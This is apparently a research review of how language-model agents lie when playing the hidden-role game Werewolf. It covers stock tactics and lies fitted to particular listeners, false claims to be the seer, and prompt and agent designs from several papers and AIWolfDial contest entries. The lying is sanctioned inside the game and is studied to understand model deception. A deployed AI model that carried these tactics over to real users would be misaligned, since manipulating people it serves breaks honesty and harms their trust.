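# Language-model agents playing Werewolf and how they lie

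## The rules of Werewolf and two ways to lie in it

Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is a party game of hidden roles. The werewolves, a few players who know one another's identities, try to survive among a larger group whose members know only their own roles. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, created the game in 1986, and Andrew Plotkin gave it the werewolf theme in 1997. Play consists almost entirely of talk, as the players argue about who the werewolves are and vote someone out. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the game. A model that draws the werewolf role has to lie, but it is unclear whether it uses tactics that any experienced player would recognise or fits each lie to what particular villagers have revealed and suspect. Distinguishing these two ways of lying requires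 some care about the rules, because they determine what each player can know.

### The seven-player game

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version that serves well as the basic game. Two players are werewolves. The village side has a seer, a doctor and three ordinary villagers. Roles are assigned at random, and each player learns only its own role, except that the two werewolves also learn each other's identity. The werewolves therefore know that the other five players are on the village side, but not which of them is the seer or the doctor.

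The game opens at night, with secret actions. One werewolf proposes a victim, and its partner sees the proposal and makes the final choice. The seer picks a living player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The doctor picks someone to protect, possibly itself, without knowing whom the werewolves have chosen. If the doctor picks their target, the victim survives. Otherwise the victim leaves the game at once, with no last words.

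In the morning, the survivors hear who died, if anyone. They then speak once each, in a fixed order. They can claim a role truthfully or falsely, share or withhold a night result, and accuse or defend players. After that they vote simultaneously, with abstention allowed, and the player with the most votes leaves the game, with ties broken at random. Everybody sees who voted for whom, but nobody learns the role of a player who has left. Then the next night begins. The village side wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win as soon as they equal the other players in number.

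A kill on the first night leaves two werewolves against four players on the village side. One wrong vote makes it two against three, and the next kill makes it two against two, and the werewolves win. Unless the doctor protects the right player, a lie that causes one wrong vote on the first day is enough for the werewolves to win.

### Why a werewolf has to lie

In this invented example, it is the first morning of a game. Grace, an ordinary villager, died in the night, and Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Edith and Farid remain. Ben and Farid are the werewolves. Carla is the seer and has checked Ana, who is not a werewolf. Dev is the doctor. Ana asks why anyone would kill Grace, and Ben agrees that it is odd. Carla says, "I can't explain yet, but leave Ana alone." Dev has no strong view. Edith says, "My vote goes to Farid unless he gives me a reason." Farid speaks last and says, "I'm an ordinary villager,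 Edith, and I slept all night like you. I'd rather hear why Carla is so sure about Ana."

If Farid had described his night honestly, the others would have voted him out, and probably Ben in the next vote. Keeping quiet is also risky. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond What to Say* that players in this game interpret silence as well as speech, and a player who holds back can look uncooperative. So Farid invents a role and an uneventful night. He knows that Ben is his partner, that the other four are all innocent, and that Grace died because he and Ben chose her. Edith knows only her own role and is guessing about the rest. Farid doesn't know who the seer is, though Carla's remark is a fairly strong hint.

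### Variants that change what players can know

Many experiments use eight players. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such version, which runs on a platform from the data-science site Kaggle and adds a fourth ordinary villager. If a player is killed every night, the village side now loses only at its second wrong vote. The seer learns the exact role of the player it checks, and players take turns speaking for up to two rounds of discussion.

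The most important difference for lying is that Game Arena reveals a player's role to everyone when the player leaves the game. Suppose Farid falsely claims to be the seer and says Edith is a werewolf, and the others vote her out. In Game Arena, they immediately learn that she was innocent and that Farid lied. Under the seven-player rules above, they could go on believing him until the game ends.

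In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept seven players and two werewolves but added a witch, who can use an antidote once and a poison once. A guard does the doctor's job. If a victim survives, the guard or the witch may have saved them, and a death in the night may be the witch's doing.

The "possessed" is a human who wants the werewolves to win. The role is standard in AIWolfDial, a recurring contest for programs that play Werewolf in ordinary language. According to *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), the five-player game has a seer, a werewolf, a possessed and two villagers, while the 13-player game has three werewolves, a possessed and several special roles on the village side. One of these is a medium, who learns whether an eliminated player was human or werewolf, an ability that would be useless if the game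 announced this to everyone. The possessed appears as human when the seer checks. A false claim to be the seer therefore does not prove that a player is a werewolf. A prompt in *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (2024) tells the model that when several players claim to be the seer, the false one is probably either the werewolf or the possessed.

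### Stock tactics and listener tracking

Farid's reply to Edith has two possible explanations. He may have said what werewolves usually say on their turn, "I'm a villager, look at someone else." This is a stock tactic, a familiar type of lie told with little regard for who is listening. Or he may have targeted Carla because her remark suggested that she was the seer, and addressed Edith by name because he needed to sway her vote. This is listener tracking, which means choosing a lie based on what particular players have revealed, know or suspect.

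Both explanations fit the sentence, so reading it more closely will not show which is right. But since the game runs in software, an experimenter can restore it to the moment before Farid speaks, change one thing and let him speak again. For example, Carla might keep quiet about Ana, or Edith might suspect Dev instead. If Farid is using a stock tactic, he should tell much the same lie at that point in the game, but if he is tracking his listeners, he should change it.

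Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Farid's wording will vary between reruns even when nothing else does. Reruns should therefore be compared by how often each type of lie appears. Let L be a type of lie, h the rest of the game so far, and d and d′ two versions of one villager's disclosure or suspicion. If the lie is a stock tactic, P(L | h, d) ≈ P(L | h, d′). If Farid is tracking the listener, the two probabilities should differ in a sensible direction. The direction matters because a model might also drop its seer claim when somebody misspells a word, which would show sensitivity to its input but not listener tracking.

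Some agents are built to use stock tactics. Xu, Yu and colleagues trained their agent partly against werewolves with preset styles: a quiet follower, an active contributor and an aggressive accuser. Each style's instruction is a single sentence about how a werewolf should behave and doesn't refer to any particular player.

A more recent example is the possessed agent that Tanaka and colleagues built for the 2026 contest. Before forming a thought, the agent retrieves three items from its stored notes and earlier thoughts, choosing those with the highest product of similarity to the latest remark, a preset weight, and a factor that shrinks with age. At the start of Day 1, the program inserts a strategy note for falsely claiming to be the seer and gives it a weight of one million, so the agent will almost always retrieve it, whatever the others are discussing. The designers chose the lie in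 advance, but the model helps decide when to tell it and how to word it, with some influence from the conversation. The agent rates its candidate thoughts from 1 to 5 and, when nobody in particular is due to speak, normally voices a considered thought only if it scores at least 4.

An agent can also use a lie that is partly fixed and partly tailored, by tracking the conversation to select a stock tactic. *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (2024) describes a crude form of this, in which a rule-based program analyses the conversation and then picks either a template line or the language model's own output.

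In *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025) describe agents that switch between two prepared strategies in the eight-player game. Support means agreeing with and defending likely allies, while Attack, for a werewolf, includes accusing villagers and posing as the seer. Each agent first rates, from 0 to 4, how likely every other player is to hold each role, then chooses a strategy using written criteria. An agent under suspicion should choose Support and avoid drawing attention. If an opponent is already under suspicion, the agent should choose Attack and press the accusation.

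With GPT-4o mini as the werewolves, the full design won 60% of its games, agents with only the role ratings won 57%, and agents with neither the ratings nor the switching won 40%. Each figure comes from 30 games, so the full design won only one more game than the agents with ratings alone, and I would not credit the switching with much on that evidence. Most of the improvement may come from a decent guess at who the seer is.

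In this intermediate case, the lie should change only when the situation crosses from one rule to another. Under the criteria of Nakamori and colleagues, a werewolf under suspicion goes quiet whether its accuser is Edith or Dev. The agent would therefore look like a listener tracker if we changed whether anyone suspects the werewolf, but changing who suspects it would show the limit of its tracking. Even that result would not be entirely clear, because the agent's prompt also refers it to its role ratings, which could steer the wording towards one player.

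A single well-aimed lie is weak evidence for the same reason. Xu, Yu and colleagues give three statements that their model proposed for a werewolf at the same moment, after concluding that player 1 was probably the seer. In one, the werewolf claims to be the seer and to have seen that player 1 is a werewolf. This is the most familiar lie in the game, with a target chosen by inference. In another, the werewolf casts suspicion on players 2 and 3, and in the third it holds back to listen. The model had the same belief about player 1 when it proposed all three.

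### The public record, secret knowledge and suspicions

"Tracking" can also mean several things, depending on what the werewolf keeps track of.

The public record is everything that all surviving players have seen: announcements, statements (such as Carla's remark about Ana), votes, and who stayed silent. In Game Arena, the line between public and private is exact because the software logs every event with a list of who may see it.

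Secret knowledge is what a player has learned in private, including its own role. For example, Carla knows that she is the seer and has cleared Ana, but Farid can only infer this. The agent built by Xu, Yu and colleagues makes such inferences explicitly by assigning every other player a probable role and a reliability from 1 to 10. It treats a player's statements as potentially true only if that player's reliability is above 6. The form it fills in for each player has no separate entry for whom that player suspects.

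Suspicions are a player's opinions about the others, and they can be wrong. Edith has announced hers, while Dev may have one that he has kept to himself. Kano and colleagues report that, according to its team, the 2025 contest entrant Character-Lab had a module for tracking trust, suspicion and alliances between players. Such a module makes listener tracking possible, but it is unclear from the description whether the agent's lies varied with what the module recorded.

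Every reply from a language model depends on the text before it, so an apt reply does not show that the model has an idea of what the villagers believe. If Edith accuses Farid and Farid answers her, a habit of answering the latest accuser can explain his reply without any notion of Edith's state of mind. What Edith says may also differ from what she thinks, since villagers bluff too. A werewolf has no direct access to anyone's thoughts, so even one that was excellent at inferring beliefs would have to work from the record of the conversation and its own actions at night. The useful cases are therefore those in which the villagers' beliefs differ from what is in the record.

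The rules can let a werewolf work out what another player knows. In a different version of the opening night, Ben and Farid attack Carla, and Dev, the doctor, happens to protect her. The players are told that nobody died. In the seven-player game werewolves cannot attack themselves or each other, so Dev can deduce that Carla is innocent. (In Game Arena he could not be so sure, because a tied vote between the werewolves also results in no death.) Farid knows whom he attacked, so he can work out that the doctor knows Carla is innocent, even without knowing who the doctor is. If he accuses her, at least the doctor will be certain that he is wrong.

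If the experimenter replays the night with Edith as the player attacked and saved, the announcement is identical, and the discussion can be too. A werewolf that avoids accusing Carla in one game and Edith in the other is responding to something outside the public record. A simple habit of not accusing last night's target would produce the same pattern, so the experimenter would also want a game in which the doctor has since claimed the role and died, removing the reason for caution.

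Studying suspicions requires a different approach, because the experimenter has to find out what the listeners think without asking them in front of everyone, which is feasible with language models. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool for the game of Mafia that questions the players about one another's roles after every public statement. It puts the questions to a copy of each player's context, the text the model receives as input, and the answers never return to the game. The experimenter can compare these beliefs with the true roles and with the votes that follow. The answers could also show whether a werewolf's lies follow a villager's unspoken suspicions.

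## How a prompted language model plays a werewolf

A language model keeps no memory of a game from one call to the next, so the program that runs the game, called the harness, has to describe the situation in a new prompt each time. The harness shows each model only what its player may see, and turns the reply into a speech, a vote or a kill. A model playing a werewolf can therefore fit a lie to a particular villager only if the prompt contains something about that villager. When researchers don't train the model further, most of their design work goes into the prompt.

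*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023) describes one of the first agents that play Werewolf by prompting a language model. Xu and colleagues used the agent for all seven players in a version of the game that includes a witch and a guard. An early version of the model behind ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, wrote every speech.

### From the game log to a speech

The full log of a long game did not fit in that model's prompt, so the agent has to select from it. The prompt always includes the last 15 messages the player has heard. With seven players, one day's speeches and votes come to 14 messages, so these 15 cover about a day.

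The program scores older messages and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. A message gets 5 points if it tells the player their own role, 4 if it reports an elimination, 3 if it reveals or guesses at somebody's role, 2 if it reports that the witch has used a potion, and 1 for anything else. In the invented game from the previous section, Carla hinted that she was the seer by telling the others to leave Ana alone. Her remark names no role, so it would probably score 1, and a day later Farid's prompt might no longer contain it.

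The agent questions itself before speaking, which gives it a second chance to recover such a remark. The language model picks five questions from a list of nine prepared for werewolves and adds two of its own. For each question, a smaller model uses sentence similarity to search everything the player has heard or concluded earlier, and the language model answers from the results. The language model then combines the answers with the recent and high-scoring messages into a few sentences, which Xu and colleagues call a reflection.

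The prepared questions show what the designers thought a werewolf should keep track of. Three are for werewolves only: whom the partner has just voted to kill, who the partner is, and whether the seer is alive and who it might be. The six that every role shares include which players have implied their roles and what would happen if the player revealed its own. These questions steer a werewolf towards guessing secret roles, and none is about whom a villager suspects. The model could use one of its two free questions for that, but it might not. When Xu and colleagues let it write all the questions itself, it produced much the same generic ones for every role, such as whether anyone had revealed a role yet.

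Before speaking, the model reasons step by step in text that the other players cannot see, then ends with a speech of at most two sentences. A single speech takes about a dozen calls to the model, including a further step that draws advice from earlier games.

To test whether each part of the agent was needed, Xu and colleagues removed parts one at a time, and an annotator judged whether each response in a sample of 50 was reasonable. The complete agent had the highest share of reasonable responses. Without the high-scoring messages, an agent might treat a dead player as alive. This rating rules out confused responses, but a werewolf's lie can be reasonable and still do nothing to convince the other players.

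### Advice from earlier games

The agent can also draw on a pool of past games. For every turn in those games, the pool holds the player's reflection, what the player then said or did, and a score. If T is the number of days the game lasted, the score is

s = 1,000 − T for players on the winning side,
s = T for players on the losing side.

After a five-day game, each statement by the winners scores 995 and each statement by the losers scores 5. The formula gives higher scores for quicker wins and slower defeats. All of a side's statements in a game get the same score regardless of quality, so a blunder scores as high as the teammate's statement that repaired it.

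In a new game, the agent looks for past reflections that closely resemble its current one (a cosine similarity above 0.85) and keeps at most 50. Preliminary trials showed that using all of them could make play worse, so the prompt presents the response with the lowest score as a bad example and those near the median as possibly good ones. Scores are close to either 1,000 or zero, depending on who won, so if most of the retrieved games were defeats, the supposedly good examples come from defeats too.

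The model compares the examples and writes one sentence of advice, which goes into the prompt. Its instructions are to look at whether a player voted or passed, protected someone or passed, and used a potion or not. One such sentence was "vote to kill someone based on your observation and analysis". Advice like this could make a player more decisive, but it contains nothing about which lie to tell or to whom.

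Xu and colleagues built pools from 10, 20, 30 and 40 games and ran 50 new games under each condition. Only the village side could use the pool, because the werewolves were meant to be a fixed opponent. With pools of 10 and 20 games, the village won more often and the games lasted longer, which the researchers also count as a sign of stronger play. With 30, the games were longer but the win rate barely changed. With 40, the win rate was slightly better but the games were shorter.

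The win rate showed no clear trend as the pool grew. Xu and colleagues suspect that their simple prompts and rough scores give the model too little to learn from. Chance could also explain this, because over 50 games a win rate near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about ten.

### Camouflage on both sides

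Xu and colleagues counted what they call camouflage on each side. They report that the villagers could learn to deceive from a pool of past games. The werewolves were meant to be a fixed opponent and had no access to the pool. But the paper reports that their behaviour also improved compared with games without a pool, and that it kept changing as the pool grew.

They define camouflage broadly, as "actions of concealing the identity or misleading others". In one example, a werewolf remarks that nobody died in the night and adds, "As a villager, I have nothing to share now." In another, the seer has learned that Player 1 is a werewolf and tells the others that Player 1 seems suspicious for talking so much. This invented reason lets the seer warn the others without revealing their own role. Seers and witches also pose as ordinary villagers to stay safe. The counts therefore combine werewolves'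 lies with the cover stories of villager-side players with special roles, and a lie aimed at one listener counts the same as one that would work in any game.

The change most likely came through the conversation. Advice from the pool altered what villagers said and how they voted, and those speeches and votes then appeared in the werewolves' prompts. This is some evidence that the werewolves' lies depended on what the others did. But the whole conversation changed at once, so the experiment cannot show whether a werewolf picked up on any villager's beliefs. If the averages are per game, camouflage could also have risen because longer games contain more speeches, even if no werewolf changed how it lied. Xu and colleagues plot the averages but report no statistical test.

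A complete game in the paper's appendix shows how poorly a werewolf's lies could fit the situation. Players 1 and 2 are the werewolves. On the second day Player 4, the seer, says that Player 2 is a werewolf. On the third day Player 2 tells everyone that Player 4 is probably the seer, which makes Player 4's accusation more believable. Player 2 never attacks Player 4 at night. On the fifth day Player 2 says, "As a villager, I still don't have any clear suspicions", and the rest of its speech matches, almost word for word, what the innocent Player 3 said the day before. All four other players vote it out.

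That last speech would count as camouflage under the definition, although it ignores the accusation that Player 2 most needed to answer. This is one game, played by a model that is weak by current standards, and better models may well avoid such mistakes. But it shows why counting deceptive statements is not enough to tell whether a werewolf is paying attention to its listeners.

Xu and colleagues also consider whether camouflage might be an error by the model. They count a statement as a hallucination if it contradicts itself or the rules. A player who says, "As the villager, I verified that Player 1 is a werewolf" is hallucinating, because villagers cannot check anyone, but a werewolf who merely claims to be a villager is not. In support, they propose asking a werewolf that has just called itself a villager why it did so. In the reply they give, the player explains that it is working with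 its teammate and will not reveal its identity unless it has to.

They call this strong evidence that the false claim was deliberate. It seems weaker than that, because the question includes the facts that the player is a werewolf and has described itself as a villager. A fluent model could produce a motive from those facts whether or not that motive influenced the earlier speech. The reply also resembles text the model may already have read.

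### Lies that the prompt suggests

The rules prompt in the same appendix ends with tips, one of which warns the player "not to reveal your own role casually unless you're cheating other players". This tip both encourages the model to conceal its role and allows it to deceive others about it. Xu and colleagues say that they added no tips about strategic behaviours when they studied those behaviours, so the line may have been absent from those games. But the prompts contain other hints about concealment. The moderator asks each player to decide whether to reveal its identity before it speaks, and one of the prepared questions is about the consequences of revealing it.

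A model's original training data may also have included text about Werewolf. To test this, Xu and colleagues changed the names of the roles, replacing "werewolf" with "pretty girl" and with words of opposite meaning. They report that similar behaviour still appeared, which is evidence against the idea that the word "werewolf" alone triggers deception. A model could still recognise the game from its rules, which describe a small group that kills at night and hides among the others by day. The rules also make lying the obvious strategy, whatever the roles are called.

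*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more direct prompt. Its games have eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a witch. Before a werewolf speaks, its prompt names its partner, lists all the speeches and instructs it to "Select a disguise role" and "Select a suspicion target". The model must return the target and a reason. In the paper's "base" mode, the model chooses which role to present in public, while in the "fixed" mode the prompt specifies the role. The seer's and witch's prompts also contain the disguise instruction.

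If a werewolf in these games poses as a villager and accuses somebody, it has done what its prompt requires. Suppose we want to know whether a model invents lies or merely follows instructions. By Bayes' rule, seeing a lie multiplies the odds in favour of invention by

P(lie | model invents) / P(lie | model follows instructions).

When the prompt asks for a disguise, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the lie barely changes the odds. A lie would be more informative if the prompt contained only the rules, and more informative still if researchers ran the same games with and without the instruction.

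The instruction doesn't specify whom to accuse or why, so a werewolf could still tailor these choices to its listeners. The prompt also gives each player a belief table with a number for every other player, where a higher number means that player is more likely to be good. This helps a villager, but a werewolf already knows who is on which side. It needs a record of what the villagers believe, which the table doesn't provide.

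In the first two sample games that He and colleagues print, werewolves played by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 say of five different players that their "perspective looks somewhat like agenda-setting" and that the group should hear them explain. Villagers played by models from several other companies also share whole sentences with one another. It is hard to believe that so many models came up with the same wording independently, so the software probably supplied some of it.

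In the second game, a werewolf accused a human villager of agenda-setting before he had said anything, and he gave this as his reason for suspecting it. The accusation still worked, and three villagers and the witch voted him out, although the werewolf itself voted for someone else. It is hard to see listener tracking in an accusation about a speech nobody had made, but an observer who looked only at the result would call it a successful lie.

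Play is less mechanical in the other two games, in which a human plays one of the werewolves. After two players on the village side criticise Player 7 for saying little, GPT-4.1, playing a werewolf, joins in "Since both P4 and P8 questioned him". Here the model does base its choice of target on suspicions that particular listeners have voiced. But joining the majority is a familiar tactic, and a model can do it by repeating the latest criticism. A human makes the only false claim to be the seer in the four games.

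He and colleagues ran these games to study temperament rather than the choice of lie. They used a 70-item questionnaire to place each model on a scale from compliant to persuasive. They then ran 20 games with each of six line-ups, in which every model had a fixed role. Werewolves won 45% of games in the two line-ups where they were played by models from the compliant end, and 10% in two line-ups where they were played by persuasive models. They conclude that an accommodating manner helps a werewolf hide.

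One of the remaining line-ups makes this doubtful. The scores for guessing roles imply that the two most compliant models, from ByteDance and Zhipu, were the werewolves both in one of the 45% line-ups and in another where the werewolves won only 20%. The models on the village side had swapped roles. With so few games, the gap between nine wins and four could be luck, but the werewolves' success may depend as much on who is listening as on how they lie.

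### Choosing when to speak

In the games described so far, the program decides whose turn it is. On some other platforms, players bid for turns. The agent that Tanaka and colleagues built for the 2026 AIWolfDial contest can speak at any moment in a ten-minute discussion, up to four times a day, and saves its last remark of the day to announce its vote. A werewolf under these rules can delay an answer, or leave an accusation unanswered and hope that the others lose interest.

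A new remark, or ten seconds of silence, sets the agent thinking. It produces one quick reaction and three more considered thoughts, each a short plan for something to say. Its rating of each thought, from 1 to 5, takes account of six things:

- whether the thought is relevant to the discussion
- whether it would sound natural
- whether this is the right moment
- whether it adds useful information
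- whether it helps the agent's side
- whether it avoids giving the agent away

If someone has addressed the agent, it always answers with its highest-rated thought. When anyone may speak, the threshold of 4 for a considered thought applies, and it rises to 4.3 when the others are waiting for another player to answer. If no considered thought reaches the threshold, the agent sometimes voices the quick reaction instead, so that it does not stay silent for too long.

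This prompt also suggests lying, by permitting "deception or strategic misdirection when it is appropriate for the agent's role". But it makes the model consider its listeners more than the 2023 questions did. To rate a thought, the model has to judge whether saying it would influence others' beliefs and, if the agent is under suspicion, reduce that suspicion.

Tanaka and colleagues give an example from a five-player game in which their agent plays George, the werewolf. On the first day, Mei claims to be the seer and says that George is a werewolf, but the players vote her out. On the second day, George is left with two villagers, Shion and Mio. Mio had voted against George. After a silence, the agent's highest-rated thought, at 4.4, is to make Mio explain again why she believed Mei, and George asks her to.

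This looks like listener tracking, since George presses Mio, the only surviving player who sided with his accuser, Mei. But almost any werewolf in his position would attack Mei's credibility. Replaying the game from this point with Shion, instead of Mio, as the player who had believed Mei would help separate the two explanations. If George still turned to Mio, his choice of listener would be little evidence of tracking.

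It is unclear whether the timing improves the conversation. Ten people watched replays of 60 games in Japanese and rated the dialogue rather than the tactics. Half the games used a simpler agent that spoke with a probability of 0.3 when nobody in particular was due to speak. The new agent averaged higher on all six scales, including 3.9 against 3.3 out of 7 for well-timed speech and silence, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people found the simpler agent more natural, three preferred the new one, and three called it a tie. The simpler agent also didn't write and rate thoughts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of better content.

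The most common complaint about the new agent was that it ignored direct questions, even when an answer might have cleared it of suspicion. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this behavior, which would look like evasion in a human werewolf, to delay. The agent needs five calls to the model before it can respond, and by then the conversation has moved on.

The same thing happens in George's game. Shion asks George why he thinks Mei was a fake and whom he will vote for. George's next remark, addressed to Mio, comes 0.2 seconds later. The agent had composed it without seeing Shion's question, so George only appears to dodge it. When Mio then addresses him, he replies that a single statement would be weak grounds for Mei's accusation. Mio agrees, and both villagers ask him again how he will vote.

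## The false claim to be the seer

In George's game, Mei and Midori both claimed to be the seer, and the main question in the first day's vote was which of them was lying. Falsely claiming to be the seer is the best-known lie in Werewolf, because in the basic game only the seer can know that somebody else is a werewolf. A seer is expected to report a check, so the liar also has to invent a result and choose which player it is about. That choice may show whether the liar is paying attention to particular villagers.

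### The claim, the invented check and the counter-claim

Suppose Farid, the werewolf who speaks last in the invented seven-player game, says, "I'm the seer. I checked Carla, and she's a werewolf." Carla is the real seer, but she has already spoken. She can vote against him, but she can't answer until the next day, if she is still in the game. If Farid had spoken before her, she could have countered, "He's lying. I'm the seer, and I checked Ana, who is innocent." The villagers would then have to decide which of them to believe, with no direct way to test either claim.

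Inventing an accusation is risky because an innocent player who is accused knows that the accuser is lying. *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* gives an example of a model making this inference. Two players claim to be the seer, and the first calls Agent 5 a werewolf while the second says Agent 5 is human. Agent 5 is a villager, so it concludes that the second player is the real seer.

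Clearing somebody doesn't have this drawback. Farid knows that Edith is innocent, so he could say he checked her, and nothing she knows would contradict him. Edith has just threatened to vote for him, so this claim might suit his audience better than accusing Carla. The possessed doesn't know who the werewolves are, so it can't choose as safely. In the five-player contest game, a possessed who accuses one of the other four players at random will accuse its own werewolf a quarter of the time.

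### How far a villager should believe a claim

Let s be the probability that the seer claims the role, and f the probability that each of the two werewolves does. Suppose nobody else ever claims it. A villager who starts with no suspicions and considers one claimant alone should believe the claim with probability

s / (s + 2f).

If s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. It would be 1 if werewolves never made the claim and about 0.31 if they always did, so the lie works best when few werewolves use it.

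The villager can also take account of who else has claimed. If the players decide independently and exactly one of them claims to be the seer, the probability that the claim is true rises to

s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + 2f(1 − s)] = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91.

This assumes that the seer is alive, but Grace, the first night's victim, might have been the seer. If the werewolves chose her at random, a surviving villager should put the probability that she was the seer at one in four, and the probability that the lone claimant is telling the truth falls to about 0.71.

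With two claimants and a living seer, the same assumptions give each claimant a probability of about 0.49 of being the seer. By contradicting Carla, Farid can reduce the villagers' confidence in her from 0.91 to about 0.49 even if they don't believe him, and this favours the werewolves because they vote together. Suppose that everybody votes to eliminate either Carla or Farid. Ben and Farid vote against Carla, Carla votes against Farid, and the other three each toss a coin. Carla loses if at least two of the three vote against her. If only one does, the vote is tied and she loses half the time. The village therefore votes out its seer with probability 1/2 + 3/16, or about 69%.

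Language models may not weigh claims this way. In *WOLF* (2025), a set of 100 games between language models, average suspicion of the real seer fell from 57.2% before it revealed information to 48.5% afterwards. A fall is to be expected, but the other players were still very suspicious of a player who was telling the truth. In a game from *Helmsman of the Masses* (2024), a real seer reports that one player is a werewolf and another a villager, and the others still distrust the player it cleared. The paper attributes this to logical flaws in the seer's statement. If real seers persuade so poorly, a werewolf may gain less from imitating one than the formula predicts.

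### What the vote costs

In the seven-player game, one wrong vote after a first-night death can lose the game. The table compares that outcome with the alternatives, assuming the doctor fails to prevent the next kill.

| First vote | After the vote | After the next kill |
|---|---|---|
| Carla, the real seer, goes | 2 werewolves, 3 others | 2 against 2: the werewolves win |
| Farid, the impostor, goes | 1 werewolf, 4 others | 1 against 3: the game continues |
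| Nobody goes | 2 werewolves, 4 others | 2 against 3: the game continues |

If the village votes Farid out, it still has to find Ben, but it can skip one day's vote without losing. When the game continues after the second night death, everyone can also deduce that Farid was a werewolf, because the werewolves would have won at that point if the first vote had removed an innocent player.

Not voting gives Carla time for another check. Werewolves cannot attack themselves or each other in this version, so killing Carla that night would show everyone that she was not a werewolf and that Farid's accusation was false. If the doctor guards her, they may be unable to kill her. If they spare her, she may find Ben. But with two werewolves against three others, the village would lose as soon as it voted out the wrong player.

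The larger problem with not voting is that it works only if the werewolves abstain too. If the four others abstain, Ben and Farid can vote Carla out by two votes to none. That would expose them both as werewolves, but they would need only one more kill to win. Under these rules, refusing to choose between the claimants is usually worse than it looks.

The five-player contest game has at most two days of voting, so players have less time to correct a mistake. There is only one werewolf, and if the possessed claims to be the seer with probability g, belief in a single claimant becomes s / (s + f + g). This is 0.47 if s = 0.9, the possessed always claims (g = 1) and the werewolf never does (f = 0). False claims by ordinary villagers can lower it further. *Towards a Strategic Werewolf AI Based on Expert Strategies in Five-Player Werewolf* (Okada and Ito, 2025) counts such claims among the sophisticated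 tactics of this version.

If the village votes out its seer on the first day and the werewolf then kills a villager, only the werewolf, the possessed and one villager remain. The werewolf and the possessed can outvote the villager, but first they have to recognise each other.

### How contest agents tell the lie

Several agents built for the AIWolfDial contest falsely claim to be the seer, in different ways. *AIWolfDial 2024* (Kano, Sahashi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the contest's 2024 edition. On Day 0 the players only greet one another and chat. The seer then makes a first check, and so starts Day 1 with a result to report.

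*An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* covers the most dangerous case for the werewolf, in which only one player claims to be the seer and correctly names the werewolf. The werewolf's side then has no chance, because a single successful vote ends the game. In this position, a plain language model replied that it was not a werewolf, that the seer was wrong, and that the others should believe it, but it did not offer a competing result from a seer's check. The agent therefore has a rule that detects the accusation and replaces the model's answer with a template, in which the werewolf claims to be the real seer and says that a check has shown its accuser to be a werewolf.

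Ten people rated how deceptive the replies were, from 1 to 5, in two such situations. The plain model's replies averaged 1.95, and those of the agent with the rules averaged 4.00. Most of the raters were volunteers from the designers' own laboratories, and they judged single replies rather than whether anyone would have changed their vote. Still, the model did not produce the stock lie by itself, even when its position strongly called for one, and a separate program had to supply it.

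In *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game*, the program invents a check for the possessed agent by picking both the player and the result at random. In the game the paper prints, Agent 2 is the possessed. It speaks first, claims to be the seer, and says it found that Agent 5, who is actually the werewolf, is human. If the program chose evenly among four players and two results, this helpful lie had a one-in-eight chance of appearing. An observer who saw only the conversation might think the possessed had identified its partner and protected it.

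Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information*, gave their possessed agent a more selective instruction. The model guesses from the Day 0 conversation who the real seer is, then claims to be the seer itself and reports that this player is a werewolf. The designers fixed the type of lie and the reported result, but the target depends on what a player may have revealed. This is limited listener tracking, and the designers decided in advance what to track.

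In the game printed in the paper, the target is easy to find because Agent 1, the possessed, and Agent 5, the real seer, have both claimed to be the seer by the end of Day 0. The next morning, Agent 5 truthfully reports that Agent 1 is human. Agent 1 replies that it is the real seer and that Agent 5 is a werewolf.

### Defending the claim

In both games, the other players ask the claimants why they checked those particular players. A real seer has a reason for its choice, or at least did make a choice, while a liar has to invent both the choice and the reason.

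In the game printed by Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues, Agent 1 falsely claims to be the seer and justifies its supposed check well. It says it checked Agent 5 because Agent 5 had been so quick to dispute its claim the day before. The order of events is right, since the check would have taken place after the dispute, and the other players can remember the dispute. Agent 3, the werewolf, says that the counter-claim looked suspicious and leans towards believing Agent 1. Three of the five players then vote out the real seer. The designers had instructed the model to lie, but the model fitted its justification to what the other players had seen.

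The real seer, by contrast, fails to argue that Agent 1 is the possessed. It knows that Agent 1 is human and is falsely claiming the role, which in this line-up makes that almost certain. But it tells the others that the claim may have been "a desperate ruse or a misunderstanding, rather than an outright deception". False claims may succeed partly because the real seer argues against them poorly.

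In the other game, Agent 2 has less to support its claim because its check was random. When asked to explain the check, it says that it is vital to find out who has ulterior motives and that being the seer gives it useful insights, which could justify checking anyone. On the first day it mostly repeats that it is the true seer and asks the others to think critically. All the other players still vote the real seer out.

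Agent 5, the werewolf in that game, never claims to be the seer. Its program picks the player who most threatens it and argues for voting against them, appealing to logic, then credibility, then emotion. The prompt used to generate these speeches describes the model as a villager. The werewolf could leave the false claim to another player because the possessed was disputing the seer's report.

### Dropping the claim

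Agent 1 drops its false claim on the second day of the game printed by Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues, when only the possessed, the werewolf and one villager remain. The villager still treats Agent 1 as the seer and asks for the night's result. Agent 1 instead confesses that it is the possessed and invented its checks, and asks the werewolf to come forward. The werewolf does so, and together they vote out the villager.

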